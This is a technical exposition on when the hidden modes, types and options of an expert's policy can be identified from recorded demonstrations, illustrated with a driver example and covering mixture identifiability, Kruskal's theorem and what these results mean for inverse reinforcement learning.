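# When hidden modes and options of an expert's policy can be identified from demonstrations, and what that means for inferring its goals

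## What does it mean to identify a policy with hidden variables?

Behaviour often depends on something that no observer records. A driver may be commuting or looking for a parking space, but a camera above the street captures only where the car is and what it does. Statisticians, econometricians and machine learning researchers have all worked on versions of this problem. They ask when a record of states and actions determines the hidden part of a decision rule, and what people can then infer from that rule about the driver's goals.

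The usual framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states s, actions a, the probability P(s'|s,a) of each next state, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines a Markov policy as the probability π(a|s) of taking each action in each state. For the driver, the state might be the block the car is on, the actions "keep speed" and "slow down", and the reward a mix of time saved and spaces found.

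A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ, and the demonstrator is the person or system that produced it. The record does not include rewards, which is why, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026), inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour is called "inverse" reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem. IRL differs from imitation learning, which copies the policy without inferring its goal. IRL has been applied to driving. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

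Standard IRL assumes one unchanging reward. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, object that human drivers shift between lane-keeping, overtaking and parking, and that a single reward function blends these aims. The alternative is to add a hidden variable z with K possible values. Each value k is a mode with its own mode policy π_k(a|s). Hidden variables also explain why sensible behaviour can look random. In an ordinary MDP, one action is generally best in each state, so an optimal driver would always do the same thing on the same block. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians account for variable behaviour by assuming that the observer sees only part of what the decision maker sees.

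### The probability of a demonstration

Let w(k|s₁) be the probability that mode k is active at the start. Let T(j|k,s), the mode transition probability, be the probability that mode j is active on reaching state s if mode k was active one step before. An observer who could see the modes would simply multiply probabilities along the sequence. An observer who cannot see them has to add up that product over every mode sequence that might lie behind the recording:

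P(s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) = C × Σ w(z₁|s₁) π_z₁(a₁|s₁) × T(z₂|z₁,s₂) π_z₂(a₂|s₂) × … × T(zₙ|zₙ₋₁,sₙ) π_zₙ(aₙ|sₙ)

The sum has Kⁿ terms, one for each sequence z₁, …, zₙ. The factor C is the probability of the first state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the state and action before it. These probabilities describe the environment, which the mode affects only through the action, so C is outside the sum. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, factor their joint probability the same way.

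Suppose the driver commutes on half of all mornings and looks for parking on the other half, and passes two blocks each time. On each block, independently, a commuting driver slows down with probability 0.1 and a searching driver with probability 0.7. Over both modes, the driver slows on both blocks on 25% of mornings, on only the first on 15%, on only the second on 15%, and on neither on 45%. So the driver slows on the second block with probability 0.625 after slowing on the first, and with probability 0.25 otherwise. The second block is the same state in both cases, but the probabilities differ because the earlier action carries information about the hidden mode.

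Sutton and colleagues point out that a policy built from longer courses of action is usually not Markov at the level of single actions, even if each component is, because each action depends on which component is active and hence on the history.

### Types, switching modes and options

The simplest hidden structure is a type, a mode that stays the same for a whole demonstration, as with the driver above. T(j|k,s) is then 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, and the sum shrinks from Kⁿ terms to K. Economists meet this structure in panel data, where the same people make choices in several periods and differ in lasting ways that the data omit. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) study it in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*.

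A mode can also switch during a demonstration. For example, the driver commutes until the office comes into view, then starts looking for a parking space. In this case T is a full table of probabilities, which may depend on the state. When each mode has its own reward function, the modes are called intentions, and Sheng and colleagues call an MDP with such a set of rewards a hidden-intention MDP.

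Options add a rule for ending. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three things: a policy, a probability β(s) of terminating in each state, and a set of states in which it may begin. Their example is opening a door. The policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, termination comes when the door is open, and the option is available only where there is a door. When one option ends, a higher-level policy μ(j|s) picks the next. In the notation of modes this gives

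T(j|k,s) = (1 − β_k(s)) × [1 if j = k, otherwise 0] + β_k(s) × μ(j|s).

An option model is therefore a switching model restricted so that the choice of the next option depends on the state and not on which option just ended.

Not every expert fits one of these forms. Sheng and colleagues simulate one whose probability of abandoning its goal is 0.15 times the number of barriers it has met, capped at 0.9. T(j|k,s) does not include that count. An analyst could make the count part of the mode, but this would require many more modes. Either way, the analyst chooses the structure before any data come in.

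### Kinds of identifiability

The unknown quantities, written together as θ, are the starting probabilities, the mode transition probabilities and the mode policies. Each θ implies one probability distribution P_θ over demonstrations. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call a model strictly identifiable when different values of θ always give different distributions, that is, when the map from θ to P_θ is injective. If two values of θ give the same distribution, they are observationally equivalent, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

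A hypothetical second driver slows on each block with probability 0.25 on four mornings out of five, and slows on every block on the fifth. Over two blocks, this driver is observationally equivalent to the first, with the same frequencies of 25%, 15%, 15% and 45%. A third block would distinguish them, because the first driver slows on all three blocks on 17.2% of mornings and the second on about 21.3%.

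Strict uniqueness is only one of several standards in use. In the table the slowing probabilities do not vary from block to block.

| Standard | What remains once the distribution is known | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | One value of θ | A driver with a single mode, who slows on 40% of passes |
| Unique up to relabelling | K! copies that differ only in the numbering of the modes | Three blocks and two types that differ and both occur |
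| Locally unique | Separate solutions with gaps between them | Two blocks, and a diary that puts commutes at 60% of trips: commuters and searchers slow with probabilities 0.155 and 0.767, or 0.645 and 0.033 |
| Generically unique | One solution up to relabelling, except for a negligible set of parameters | Three blocks and any two types; uniqueness fails only if the types coincide or one never occurs |
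| Partially identifiable | A range of solutions narrower than the model allows | Two blocks and no diary: the type that slows less accounts for between 36% and 80% of mornings |

Relabelling does little harm. Allman and colleagues count identifiability up to relabelling as a form of strict identifiability, though they warn that relabelling can cause problems for Bayesian methods. It does mean that the analyst has to supply a name such as "looking for parking" for mode 2, because the recording doesn't contain one.

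Local uniqueness is useful when we can use outside knowledge to pick the right solution. In the diary example, if we are confident that searchers slow more often than commuters, we can discard the second pair. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) describes an economic model with one positive and one negative solution, where theory implies which sign is correct.

Many of the known theorems prove generic uniqueness. Practitioners had used mixtures of yes-or-no variables for decades, for example to classify bacteria, although mathematicians knew that such mixtures are not strictly identifiable. Allman and colleagues developed their results partly to explain this. With enough variables, the parameters that cannot be identified form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall in it with probability zero. Having fewer parameters than the observable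 distributions have dimensions does not guarantee generic uniqueness. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. The model has 14 parameters and the space of observable distributions has 15 dimensions, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, and infinitely many parameter values produce a typical one of them. Their theorems also assume that the number of classes is known, which an observer of a real expert can seldom assume.

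Lewbel explains generic identification by imagining that nature draws the parameters at random, but experts do not choose policies at random. A commuter and a driver searching for parking both stop at red lights, and their mode policies may agree exactly in many states. Although such agreement is mathematically negligible, it is common in driving, so applying a generic theorem to an expert requires checking that the expert is not one of its exceptions.

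Even when a policy is partially identifiable, the observer may learn very little about it. If the camera covers one block, the observer learns only that the driver slows on 40% of mornings, and infinitely many combinations of shares and slowing probabilities average to 40%. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that the same failure occurs when the action itself is hidden. An observer who sees only what follows each observation, under one behaviour policy, cannot in general separate the actions' effects from their probabilities, and the solutions that fit the data differ by more than a relabelling of the actions.

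### What unlimited data settle

Let h be the history up to the present: all states so far, including the current state s, and all earlier actions. The probability of a demonstration splits into the environment's factor C and one factor P(a|h) for each action taken. Each of these has the form

P(a|h) = Σ b(k|h) π_k(a|s),

where the sum runs over the modes and b(k|h) is the probability that mode k is active given the history. For the driver who has just slowed on the first block, the probability of searching is 0.875, and 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 gives the 0.625 found earlier. An observer with unlimited demonstrations learns the left-hand side of this equation exactly. The two ingredients on the right remain hidden, and only assumptions can separate them.

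Even the left-hand side is available only for histories that occur. If the driver never enters a certain street, no recording shows what the driver would do there in either mode. Lewbel makes the same point about experiments, noting that unlimited laboratory data cannot show what happens at temperatures where nobody can run the experiment.

Identification also depends on the form of the data. If the hidden variable is a type, "unlimited data" has to mean many demonstrations, because a single endless one would show only one type. The data must also preserve the order of events. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a minimal example with one state and two actions, in which the agent repeats the first action a fixed number of times and then takes the second, which ends the episode. With two repetitions and a discount factor of 0.9, a memoryless policy that stops with probability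 of about 0.30 at every step produces the same discounted visit frequencies. Its episodes vary in length while the original's never do, but the difference is lost if only the totals are kept. Kang's lecture note assumes data reduced in roughly this way, to independent triples of state, action and next state. These suit the note's case of one expert with a Markov policy, but they would give no sign of a hidden mode.

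From full sequences, an observer can tell that the driver's choice on the second block depends on the first. This doesn't show that modes exist, because a driver without modes could produce sequences with the same probabilities by remembering the first block and slowing on the second with probability 0.625 after slowing on the first and 0.25 otherwise. Lewbel holds that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. Here the model has to specify the number of modes, how long they last, and whether each mode's policy stays the same over time.

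### Identifiability and estimation

Identifiability concerns what infinite data would determine, while estimation concerns how close an algorithm comes with the data available. Allman and colleagues describe identifiability as a prerequisite for estimation, since nobody can consistently estimate a parameter that is not identifiable. Ng and Russell's original paper covers both settings. Two of its three algorithms assume that the observer knows the expert's entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of demonstrations. In both settings, many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, so even knowing the entire policy does not determine the expert's reward function.

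A policy can be identifiable but still hard to estimate. If commuters slowed with probability 0.39 and searchers with probability 0.41, three blocks would still determine both numbers in principle, but an analyst would need an enormous number of mornings to estimate them. Lewbel calls a related problem weak identification, which eases as the sample grows. Guarantees for algorithms also concern estimation. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that, under regularity conditions, expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden variables and re-fitting the parameters, comes close to the true parameters of a variant of the option model.

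A good fit is not evidence that a model is identifiable. Sheng and colleagues rank methods by the probability that each fitted model gives to held-out demonstrations. This is a fair test of prediction, but two observationally equivalent models always get the same score. A more useful warning sign is that an algorithm reaches different, equally good solutions from different starting points, which Allman and colleagues mention as a way to detect multiple solutions.

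### From behaviour to policy, and from policy to reward

To infer an expert's goals from demonstrations, we thus need to know first whether the demonstrations determine the mode policies and the rule for moving between modes, and then whether each mode policy determines a reward. Even without hidden variables, a known policy determines the reward at best up to potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave behaviour unchanged.

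Assuming that each mode serves a goal does little to answer the first question, because on its own it excludes almost no candidate modes. In the model that Kang uses, experts choose better actions more often but not always, and the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) makes any policy π without zero probabilities optimal. Every candidate set of such mode policies therefore has rewards that justify it. Sheng and colleagues fit intentions and rewards jointly, but their procedure would fit rival sets of modes that predict the same behaviour equally well unless the analyst also restricted which rewards are possible.

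## Why can different hidden policies produce exactly the same behaviour?

The smallest example of the problem needs one state and one choice. A driver who comes to a certain fork turns left half the time, and earlier visits give no clue to the next turn. Suppose an analyst assumes two modes, each active on half of the visits. In model A, one mode always turns left and the other always turns right. In model B, one mode turns left with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Both models give the correct frequency of left turns:

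A: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

B: ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* uses the same numbers to prove its result about hidden actions. At the fork, the modes are hidden rather than the actions, but the same algebra applies.

Renumbering the modes cannot turn A into B, because the modes turn left with probabilities 0 and 1 in A but 3/4 and 1/4 in B. If A is right, anyone who knew the mode could predict the turn with certainty, perhaps because the driver has two destinations, whereas under B the best prediction from the mode would still be wrong one time in four. A third analyst could use no modes and describe a driver who turns left or right with equal probability.

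### When the expert redraws its mode at every step

The same thing happens with any number of states, actions and modes if the expert draws a new mode at each step and the probability w_k(s) of drawing mode k depends only on the current state. The mode transition probability T(j|k,s) is then w_j(s), whatever the previous mode k was. For a demonstration of two steps, the sum over hidden mode sequences is

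Σ w_z₁(s₁) π_z₁(a₁|s₁) × w_z₂(s₂) π_z₂(a₂|s₂),

where z₁ and z₂ each run over all K modes. The second half of each term does not involve z₁, so the double sum splits into a product of two single sums:

[Σ w_k(s₁) π_k(a₁|s₁)] × [Σ w_k(s₂) π_k(a₂|s₂)].

Each bracket is the overall policy π(a|s) = Σ w_k(s) π_k(a|s) at one step. Longer demonstrations split in the same way, which gives

P(s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) = C × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ).

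The modes and their shares affect this probability only through π. Two models with the same π therefore assign the same probability to every demonstration and to every set of independent demonstrations, however large. The history doesn't help distinguish the models, because it contains no information about a mode that the expert draws afresh.

It remains to show that many models share the same π. Take any model whose modes differ in some state where the expert uses them, and pull every mode part of the way towards the average:

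π_k*(a|s) = (1 − λ) π_k(a|s) + λ π(a|s), with λ between 0 and 1.

The average of the new modes is (1 − λ)π + λπ, which is π again. Model B is model A with λ = ½. Since λ can take infinitely many values and K modes can be renumbered in only K! ways, almost all of these models are more than a renumbering of the original.

With four modes and three actions, each state has eight unknown action probabilities and three unknown shares, but the data supply only two numbers. Those numbers still set some limits. If the driver never turns right at the fork, no mode in use there ever turns right. But the mode then makes no visible difference at the fork, and its shares could be anything. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes a similar problem with hidden actions. If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state without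 using its action label.

The mixture of experts is a standard machine learning model with this structure. Its "experts" are the mixture's components, which correspond to modes here, and a "gating network" sets their shares from the input (Green, 2017, *Introduction to finite mixtures*). *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) describes the identifiability of these models as an outstanding problem and advises special care with discrete data. When the actions are discrete and the policies unrestricted, the argument above shows that the components can't be identified. Such a model can match an expert's behaviour perfectly even if its components correspond to nothing in the expert.

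Modes that persist can contain the same ambiguity. Suppose the driver searches for parking for several blocks at a time, but tosses a coin at each fork to choose between a "left" submode and a "right" submode. Observing a long search doesn't help us determine whether these submodes follow model A or model B. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, construct such cases for hidden Markov models, in which a chain of hidden states produces the observations. They split one hidden state into two halves with the same probabilities for the next state, and show that two different pairs of distributions for the halves produce identical data.

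### How much the form of the policies matters

The proof allows each mode to have any policy. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) notes that unique recovery of a non-identifiable mixture requires further structure, such as linear independence of the components. This independence must hold across the whole family of distributions that the analyst allows, not just among the components of one model. The two modes of model A are linearly independent, but model A is still not unique. Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that finite mixtures are identifiable up to relabelling exactly when no member of the family is a weighted sum of finitely many others, and *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) restates this theorem. Unrestricted policies over two actions fail this test, because a mode that turns left with probability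 3/4 is itself a mixture of "always left" and "always right".

Suppose the observer records the steering angle, and each mode produces angles that vary normally around its own average. With unlimited data from a single fork, the observer could then work out each mode's average, its spread and how often it occurs, even if the driver redraws the mode at random on every visit.

Green recounts that in 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon found a lopsided distribution of body proportions in shore crabs and suspected that the population was diverging into two groups. Karl Pearson fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to the measurements. Inferring two groups from this fit depends heavily on the assumption that each group is normally distributed. If a single group of crabs can have a lopsided distribution, the same measurements are no evidence of two groups.

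Restrictions can also help with discrete actions if they link one state to another. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) discusses mixtures in which the probability of "yes" follows an S-shaped logistic curve in some recorded variable. Without such a variable, and with one yes-or-no answer per case, two components are not identifiable, as at the fork. If the variable takes q different values, a 1991 theorem by Follmann and Lambert guarantees that up to √(q + 2) − 1 components are identifiable, so seven values are enough for two components. The data still determine only the overall policy, but few pairs of logistic curves average to that policy at all seven values.

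### Duplicate, unused and rare modes

Data that separate two modes may not show that there are only two. Three blocks of driving are enough to identify the modes of a driver who commutes on half of all mornings and searches for parking on the other half, but only if the analyst knows that there are two modes. An analyst who allows three can split the searching mode into one with 20% of mornings and another with 30%, both of which slow with probability 0.7. The analyst can also add a third mode with a share of zero and any policy. Neither change affects the probability of any demonstration.

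Green discusses both possibilities and quotes Rousseau and Mengersen, who consider this a much stronger kind of non-identifiability than swapped labels. In Green's view, swapped labels are not a failure of identifiability, because the numbers are a product of the notation. The important facts are which policies occur and how often. For types, an analyst can therefore list each distinct policy once with its total share, which also merges duplicates and drops unused types. An analyst who skips this step and assigns a reward to every fitted mode may count one goal twice, or describe a goal that the driver never pursues.

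Merging modes takes more care when the driver can switch between them. Suppose the driver sometimes searches with the radio on and sometimes with it off. If the radio affects neither the driving nor the chance that the search ends, we cannot tell from the recording how often the driver turns it on. In general, according to Alexandrovich and colleagues, hidden states with the same output can be merged without any visible effect if they also have the same probability of moving to each of the other merged groups. But two modes with the same policy are not always redundant. If the driver gives up only after a patient stage has turned into an impatient one, the lengths of the searches can reveal both stages, even though the driver slows equally often in each.

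Researchers who divide demonstrations into reusable skills must also choose how long each skill lasts. A model could treat a whole demonstration as one skill or start a new skill at every step. An option that ends and is immediately chosen again can also look exactly like one that continues. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) reports that many solutions, including degenerate ones, often maximise the likelihood equally well, and adds a term to the objective to choose between them. This term expresses a preference for one kind of explanation and can lead to more useful skills, but the demonstrations do not show that the expert shares that preference.

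Unlike an unused mode, a rare mode may eventually show up with enough data, but the two are hard to tell apart when data is limited. For example, if a driver uses an emergency mode on one morning in a thousand, a recording of 1,000 independent mornings has a 37% chance of not including it.

### States that a mode never reaches

A mode's policy in a state affects the data only if the mode is sometimes active there. Suppose the driver always commutes on the motorway and starts looking for parking only in town. The camera may record the motorway every day, but the recordings don't determine π_k(a|s) for the searching mode there. One model might have a searching driver slow down at every exit, and another might have the driver keep to full speed. Both fit the recordings, but their predictions would differ if the driver one day had to start searching on the motorway. If two modes differ only in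 states that the demonstrations never reach, a model that merges them fits equally well.

Demonstrations can also leave the reward undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a form of IRL where the expert's choices are partly random, the reward can change arbitrarily in situations that the expert reaches with probability zero, as well as through potential shaping.

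### Labels that change meaning from state to state

An observer who knew the correct set of mode policies in each state might still not know which policy in one state belongs with which policy in another. Suppose a driver with two modes comes to two forks. At the first, one mode turns left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. At the second, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. If the modes are equally common and the driver redraws the mode at each fork, the driver turns left 55% of the time at both. The data would be the same whether the mode with 0.9 at the first fork has 0.8 or 0.3 at the second. With 0.8, each mode favours the same direction at both forks, while with 0.3, each mode reverses direction. With two modes and ten states, there are 512 ways to match the policies across states, even after the analyst has fixed the numbering of the modes in one state.

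This problem can remain even without the one-step ambiguity. *Mixtures of Experts Models* gives an example with two equally large groups, normally distributed outcomes and a single recorded variable, gender. Among women the group averages are 2 and 1, and among men they are 4 and −1. The data determine all four averages, but each person appears only once, so the data don't show which women and men belong to the same group. Compared with the women's average, the men's may be 2 higher in one group and 2 lower in the other, or 3 lower in one and 3 higher in the other. When the example replaces gender with three time points and assumes that each group follows a straight line, only one pairing still fits. In simulations with 100 observations, the fitting algorithm found both solutions when the variable had two values, and only the true one when it had three.

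The analyst could also match modes across states by their shares if those shares differed, for example if one mode had a share of 70% in every state. According to *Mixtures of Experts Models*, such constraints rarely hold in practice, and they give no guarantee if the shares vary with the state.

Lachapelle describes the corresponding problem for hidden actions, where a learned label may stand for "left" in one state and "right" in another. No single mapping from labels to actions then works in every state, and learning a separate mapping for each state is likely to take more labelled examples. Modes can have the same problem. If an analyst names mode 2 "looking for parking" after studying one street, the name may be wrong on the next street, where mode 2 may stand for the commuter. Under some conditions, continuity between neighbouring states rules out such swaps.

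### What can break the tie

Separating observationally equivalent models takes a different kind of data or a narrower class of models. Four things can help:

- Repeated choices by the same type. If a driver keeps one mode for a whole demonstration, each choice is evidence about the mode behind the others. *Mixtures of Experts Models* simulates two data sets with 500 yes-or-no outcomes each. Five outcomes from each of 100 cases were enough to locate the two groups' probabilities, but two outcomes from each of 250 cases were not.
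- Persistence of modes over time. If a search usually lasts several blocks, what the driver does on one block is evidence about the mode on the next.
- Known differences between demonstrators. Suppose a second driver has the same modes as the first but turns left at the fork 80% of the time. This excludes model B, whose modes cannot average more than 75%. It does not single out model A, because modes that turn left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 fit both drivers too.
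- Restrictions on the form of the policies, such as normally distributed steering angles or a logistic curve across states. These can work even when the expert redraws its mode at every step, but the answer is only as reliable as the restriction.

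## When can a type that stays fixed for a whole demonstration be recovered?

If a driver's type is fixed and the policy depends only on the current state, two choices at the same fork correlate only because drivers of different types favour different turns. An analyst can infer the types from this correlation if each demonstration contains enough choices.

### Why three choices succeed where two fail

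Suppose that two types of driver are equally common, and that every demonstration passes the same fork several times. One type goes left with probability 0.9 on each pass and the other with probability 0.3. (The commuters and searchers of the earlier example kept their speed with these same probabilities.) The first turn is a left in 60% of demonstrations, and the first two turns are both lefts in 45%:

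½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6

½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.45

If all drivers went left with probability 0.6, the second figure would be only 0.36. The extra 0.09 shows that drivers differ, but not how. Both figures also fit the rival explanation from the earlier example, in which 20% of drivers never go left and 80% go left with probability 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45.

Any two probabilities p < 0.6 < q also fit, with suitable shares, if (q − 0.6)(0.6 − p) = 0.09.

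A third pass rules out the rival explanation. Three lefts in a row have probability ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ = 0.378 under the true types, but 0.8 × 0.75³ = 0.3375 under the rival ones. The three figures also let the analyst calculate the types directly. Let the two unknown probabilities be the roots of x² − bx + c. Each root satisfies x² = bx − c and therefore x³ = bx² − cx. Averaging these equations over the types gives

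0.45 = 0.6b − c

0.378 = 0.45b − 0.6c

The solution is b = 1.2 and c = 0.27, and the roots of x² − 1.2x + 0.27 are 0.9 and 0.3. The overall figure of 0.6 then gives each type's share, so the analyst doesn't need to assume that the types are equally common. An analyst who already knew that they were would need only two passes, because the two probabilities would have to lie equally far above and below 0.6, at a distance of √0.09 = 0.3.

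The calculation fails only when the extra amount, here 0.09, is zero. That amount is the product of the two shares and the squared difference between the types, so it is zero only when the types are identical or one of them never occurs. With a small sample, the calculation can be unreliable even when the amount is not zero. With 100 demonstrations, the standard error of the third figure is about 0.05, larger than the 0.04 gap between the two explanations. With 2,000 demonstrations, the standard error is about 0.01.

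The first part of this problem also arises when AI systems are trained on people's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's comparisons between two answers are anonymous, no method in a broad class that covers most practical ones can consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people. Pairs of comparisons by the same person are enough. Like the second pass at the fork, they reveal the spread of the types but not yet the types themselves. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers another source of disagreement, forced choices, which can hide answers such as indifference. Repetition helps here too, because if everyone is indifferent and picks at random each time, one person's choices are uncorrelated.

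### Kruskal's theorem

Few demonstrations return to the same fork repeatedly. Suppose instead that drivers of two types each pass three different forks. The seven unknowns are the six left-turn probabilities, one for each type at each fork, and the share of drivers who are of the first type. The frequencies of the eight possible turn sequences add up to 1, so only seven are independent. With two forks, there would be five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

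Matching the counts doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues rely on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which gives a condition for uniqueness. It concerns the three-way array of probabilities for action u at the first fork, v at the second and x at the third:

P(u, v, x) = Σ w_k π_k(u|s₁) π_k(v|s₂) π_k(x|s₃),

where w_k is the share of type k. For each fork, write the types' policies as the rows of a matrix. Its Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every type occurs and

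I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the array determines all the shares and policies up to relabelling. Two forks would give an ordinary table, which is a product of matrices. Anyone can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors without changing the product, and many of the new factors are also valid probabilities.

For two types, the ranks must add up to six, so the types have to differ at all three forks. A red light where both types stop doesn't count as one of the three observations.

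The theorem also shows which policies at different forks belong to the same type, because any relabelling of the types must be the same at every fork. The earlier driver's modes go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 at one fork and 0.8 and 0.3 at the next. If the modes are equally common types, the driver goes left at both forks 39% of the time when 0.9 is paired with 0.8, and 21.5% of the time when 0.9 is paired with 0.3.

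The theorem can't be applied to three types with only three binary choices, because each rank is at most 2 and the sum has to reach 8. Allman and colleagues therefore combine several choices into one observation, so that two binary choices become one choice with four outcomes. They show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 binary choices are enough for generic uniqueness, where the brackets mean rounding up. Five choices are therefore enough for three or four types, and seven for up to eight. Goodman's three-class example, which was not identifiable from four observations, would be generically identifiable with a fifth.

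These formulas apply when the probabilities can differ from one choice to the next. If the driver keeps passing the same fork, only the number of left turns matters, so T passes give T independent numbers. K types have 2K − 1 unknowns, so the analyst needs 2K − 1 passes. Four types require seven passes of one fork, compared with five different forks.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows K. Suppose there are three equally common types, which go left at one fork with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Over three passes, two equally common types with probabilities of about 0.173 and 0.827 give every sequence of turns the same probability as the three types do, so no test could find the third type. A fourth pass would separate the two cases only slightly, since four lefts in a row have a probability of 24.0% with three types and 23.4% with two. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel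 Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) develops a likelihood-ratio test and a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, for choosing the number of types.

### When each choice affects the next state

Left and right turns usually lead to different forks, so the states in a demonstration are evidence about earlier choices. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) show how to account for this in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, the working paper behind their 2009 article.

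They begin by dividing out the transitions. Let q_k(s₁,a₁) be the probability that a driver of type k starts in state s₁ and takes action a₁. If all types face the same environment, a demonstration with three steps has probability

P(s₂|s₁,a₁) P(s₃|s₂,a₂) × Σ w_k q_k(s₁,a₁) π_k(a₂|s₂) π_k(a₃|s₃).

The analyst can estimate the two transition probabilities directly from the recordings and divide by them, which leaves a sum of the same form as Kruskal's array. For example, if a left turn leads to a certain bridge one time in ten, dividing by that probability makes each recording of that event count ten times.

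The next step is to arrange the resulting numbers in two matrices, U and V. With a single fork and two types, U contains 1, the frequency of one left turn and the frequency of two. V contains the same frequencies with one more left turn at the start. In the worked example, with semicolons between rows, they are

U = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 0.45]

V = [0.6, 0.45; 0.45, 0.378]

For K types, both matrices have K rows and K columns, and the analyst fills them with choices from K − 1 different states.

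Both matrices have a hidden structure. Let L be the matrix whose row for type k consists of 1 followed by that type's left-turn probabilities in the K − 1 states. Let W be the diagonal matrix of shares, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities q_k of starting in a chosen state and turning left there. Then U = LᵀWL and V = LᵀWDL. If L is invertible, so is U, and

U⁻¹V = L⁻¹DL.

The shares cancel out of U⁻¹V, leaving a matrix whose eigenvalues are the entries of D and whose eigenvectors are the columns of L⁻¹. The eigenvectors' scale is arbitrary, but it is fixed by requiring each row of L to start with 1. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the analyst can therefore recover every type's choice probabilities, and then the shares. In the worked example, U⁻¹V is [0, −0.27; 1, 1.2], whose eigenvalues are the roots of x² − 1.2x + 0.27, the same quadratic as before.

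The rank condition requires L to be invertible. For three types and two forks, this means that the points representing the types must not lie on a straight line, where each point's coordinates are that type's left-turn probabilities at the two forks. Types at (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2) fail because the middle type behaves like an even mixture of the other two. Longer demonstrations can help because they also make products of choice probabilities available. With three states, three steps can be enough for up to four types, and five steps for up to ten.

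If drivers have habits, such as tending to turn right after a left, consecutive choices are no longer independent given the type. Kasahara and Shimotsu then select demonstrations in which steps 1, 3 and 5 all show the same state and action. Given the type, the events at steps 2, 4 and 6 are independent, because the steps next to them are all fixed. The result needs six steps because these three free steps replace the three forks. It also holds when types face different transition probabilities.

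The table lists what the simplest result assumes about an expert.

| Assumption | Meaning for the driver | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The type is fixed | Nobody starts searching halfway through a demonstration | The analyst needs a model with switching modes |
| Given the state, the last action doesn't affect the choice | No habits | Six steps |
| Transitions are the same for all types | Commuters and searchers have equally responsive cars | Six steps |
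| Any state can follow any state and action | Every block can come directly after every turn | Four steps can work, but sometimes for fewer types |
| The types respond differently to enough states | No type is an average of the others at the chosen forks | Longer demonstrations may help |
| The types differ in how often they begin with some state and action | Commuters and searchers start in different places or make different first turns | Four steps |

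The fourth assumption is false on any real street map and in most physical tasks. Kasahara and Shimotsu discuss a model of a bus company that decides when to replace engines, in which recorded mileage can rise by at most two units per period. The analyst can still identify three types from four periods by using groups of mileages that are reachable from one another. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) requires only that an expert can eventually get from any state to any other. In its model, each type combines one of K rewards with one of H levels of randomness in choosing actions, and the analyst knows the environment. With the scale of the rewards fixed and potential shaping excluded, demonstrations with at least 2KH|S| − 1 actions determine the types up to relabelling, where |S| is the number of states. For two rewards, two levels and a grid of 80 cells, this is 639 actions, although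 shorter demonstrations may also suffice.

Repeated choices can come from several decision-makers who share a hidden type. In another of Kasahara and Shimotsu's examples, several firms compete in each local market, and the hidden type belongs to the market. Three firms over two periods can then be enough. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same structure, with a type that is drawn once for each market and then stays fixed. By analogy, the choices of several drivers on the same morning could together reveal a road closure that is missing from the recording.

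*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) extends the theory to decisions with a discrete and a continuous part, such as a turn and a speed. Its method needs six periods of data when it uses the previous choice as a source of variation, and three when a suitable variable from the current period is available. It also assumes that any type could produce every possible observation, which excludes a type of driver who never turns left.

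### Types on a continuous scale

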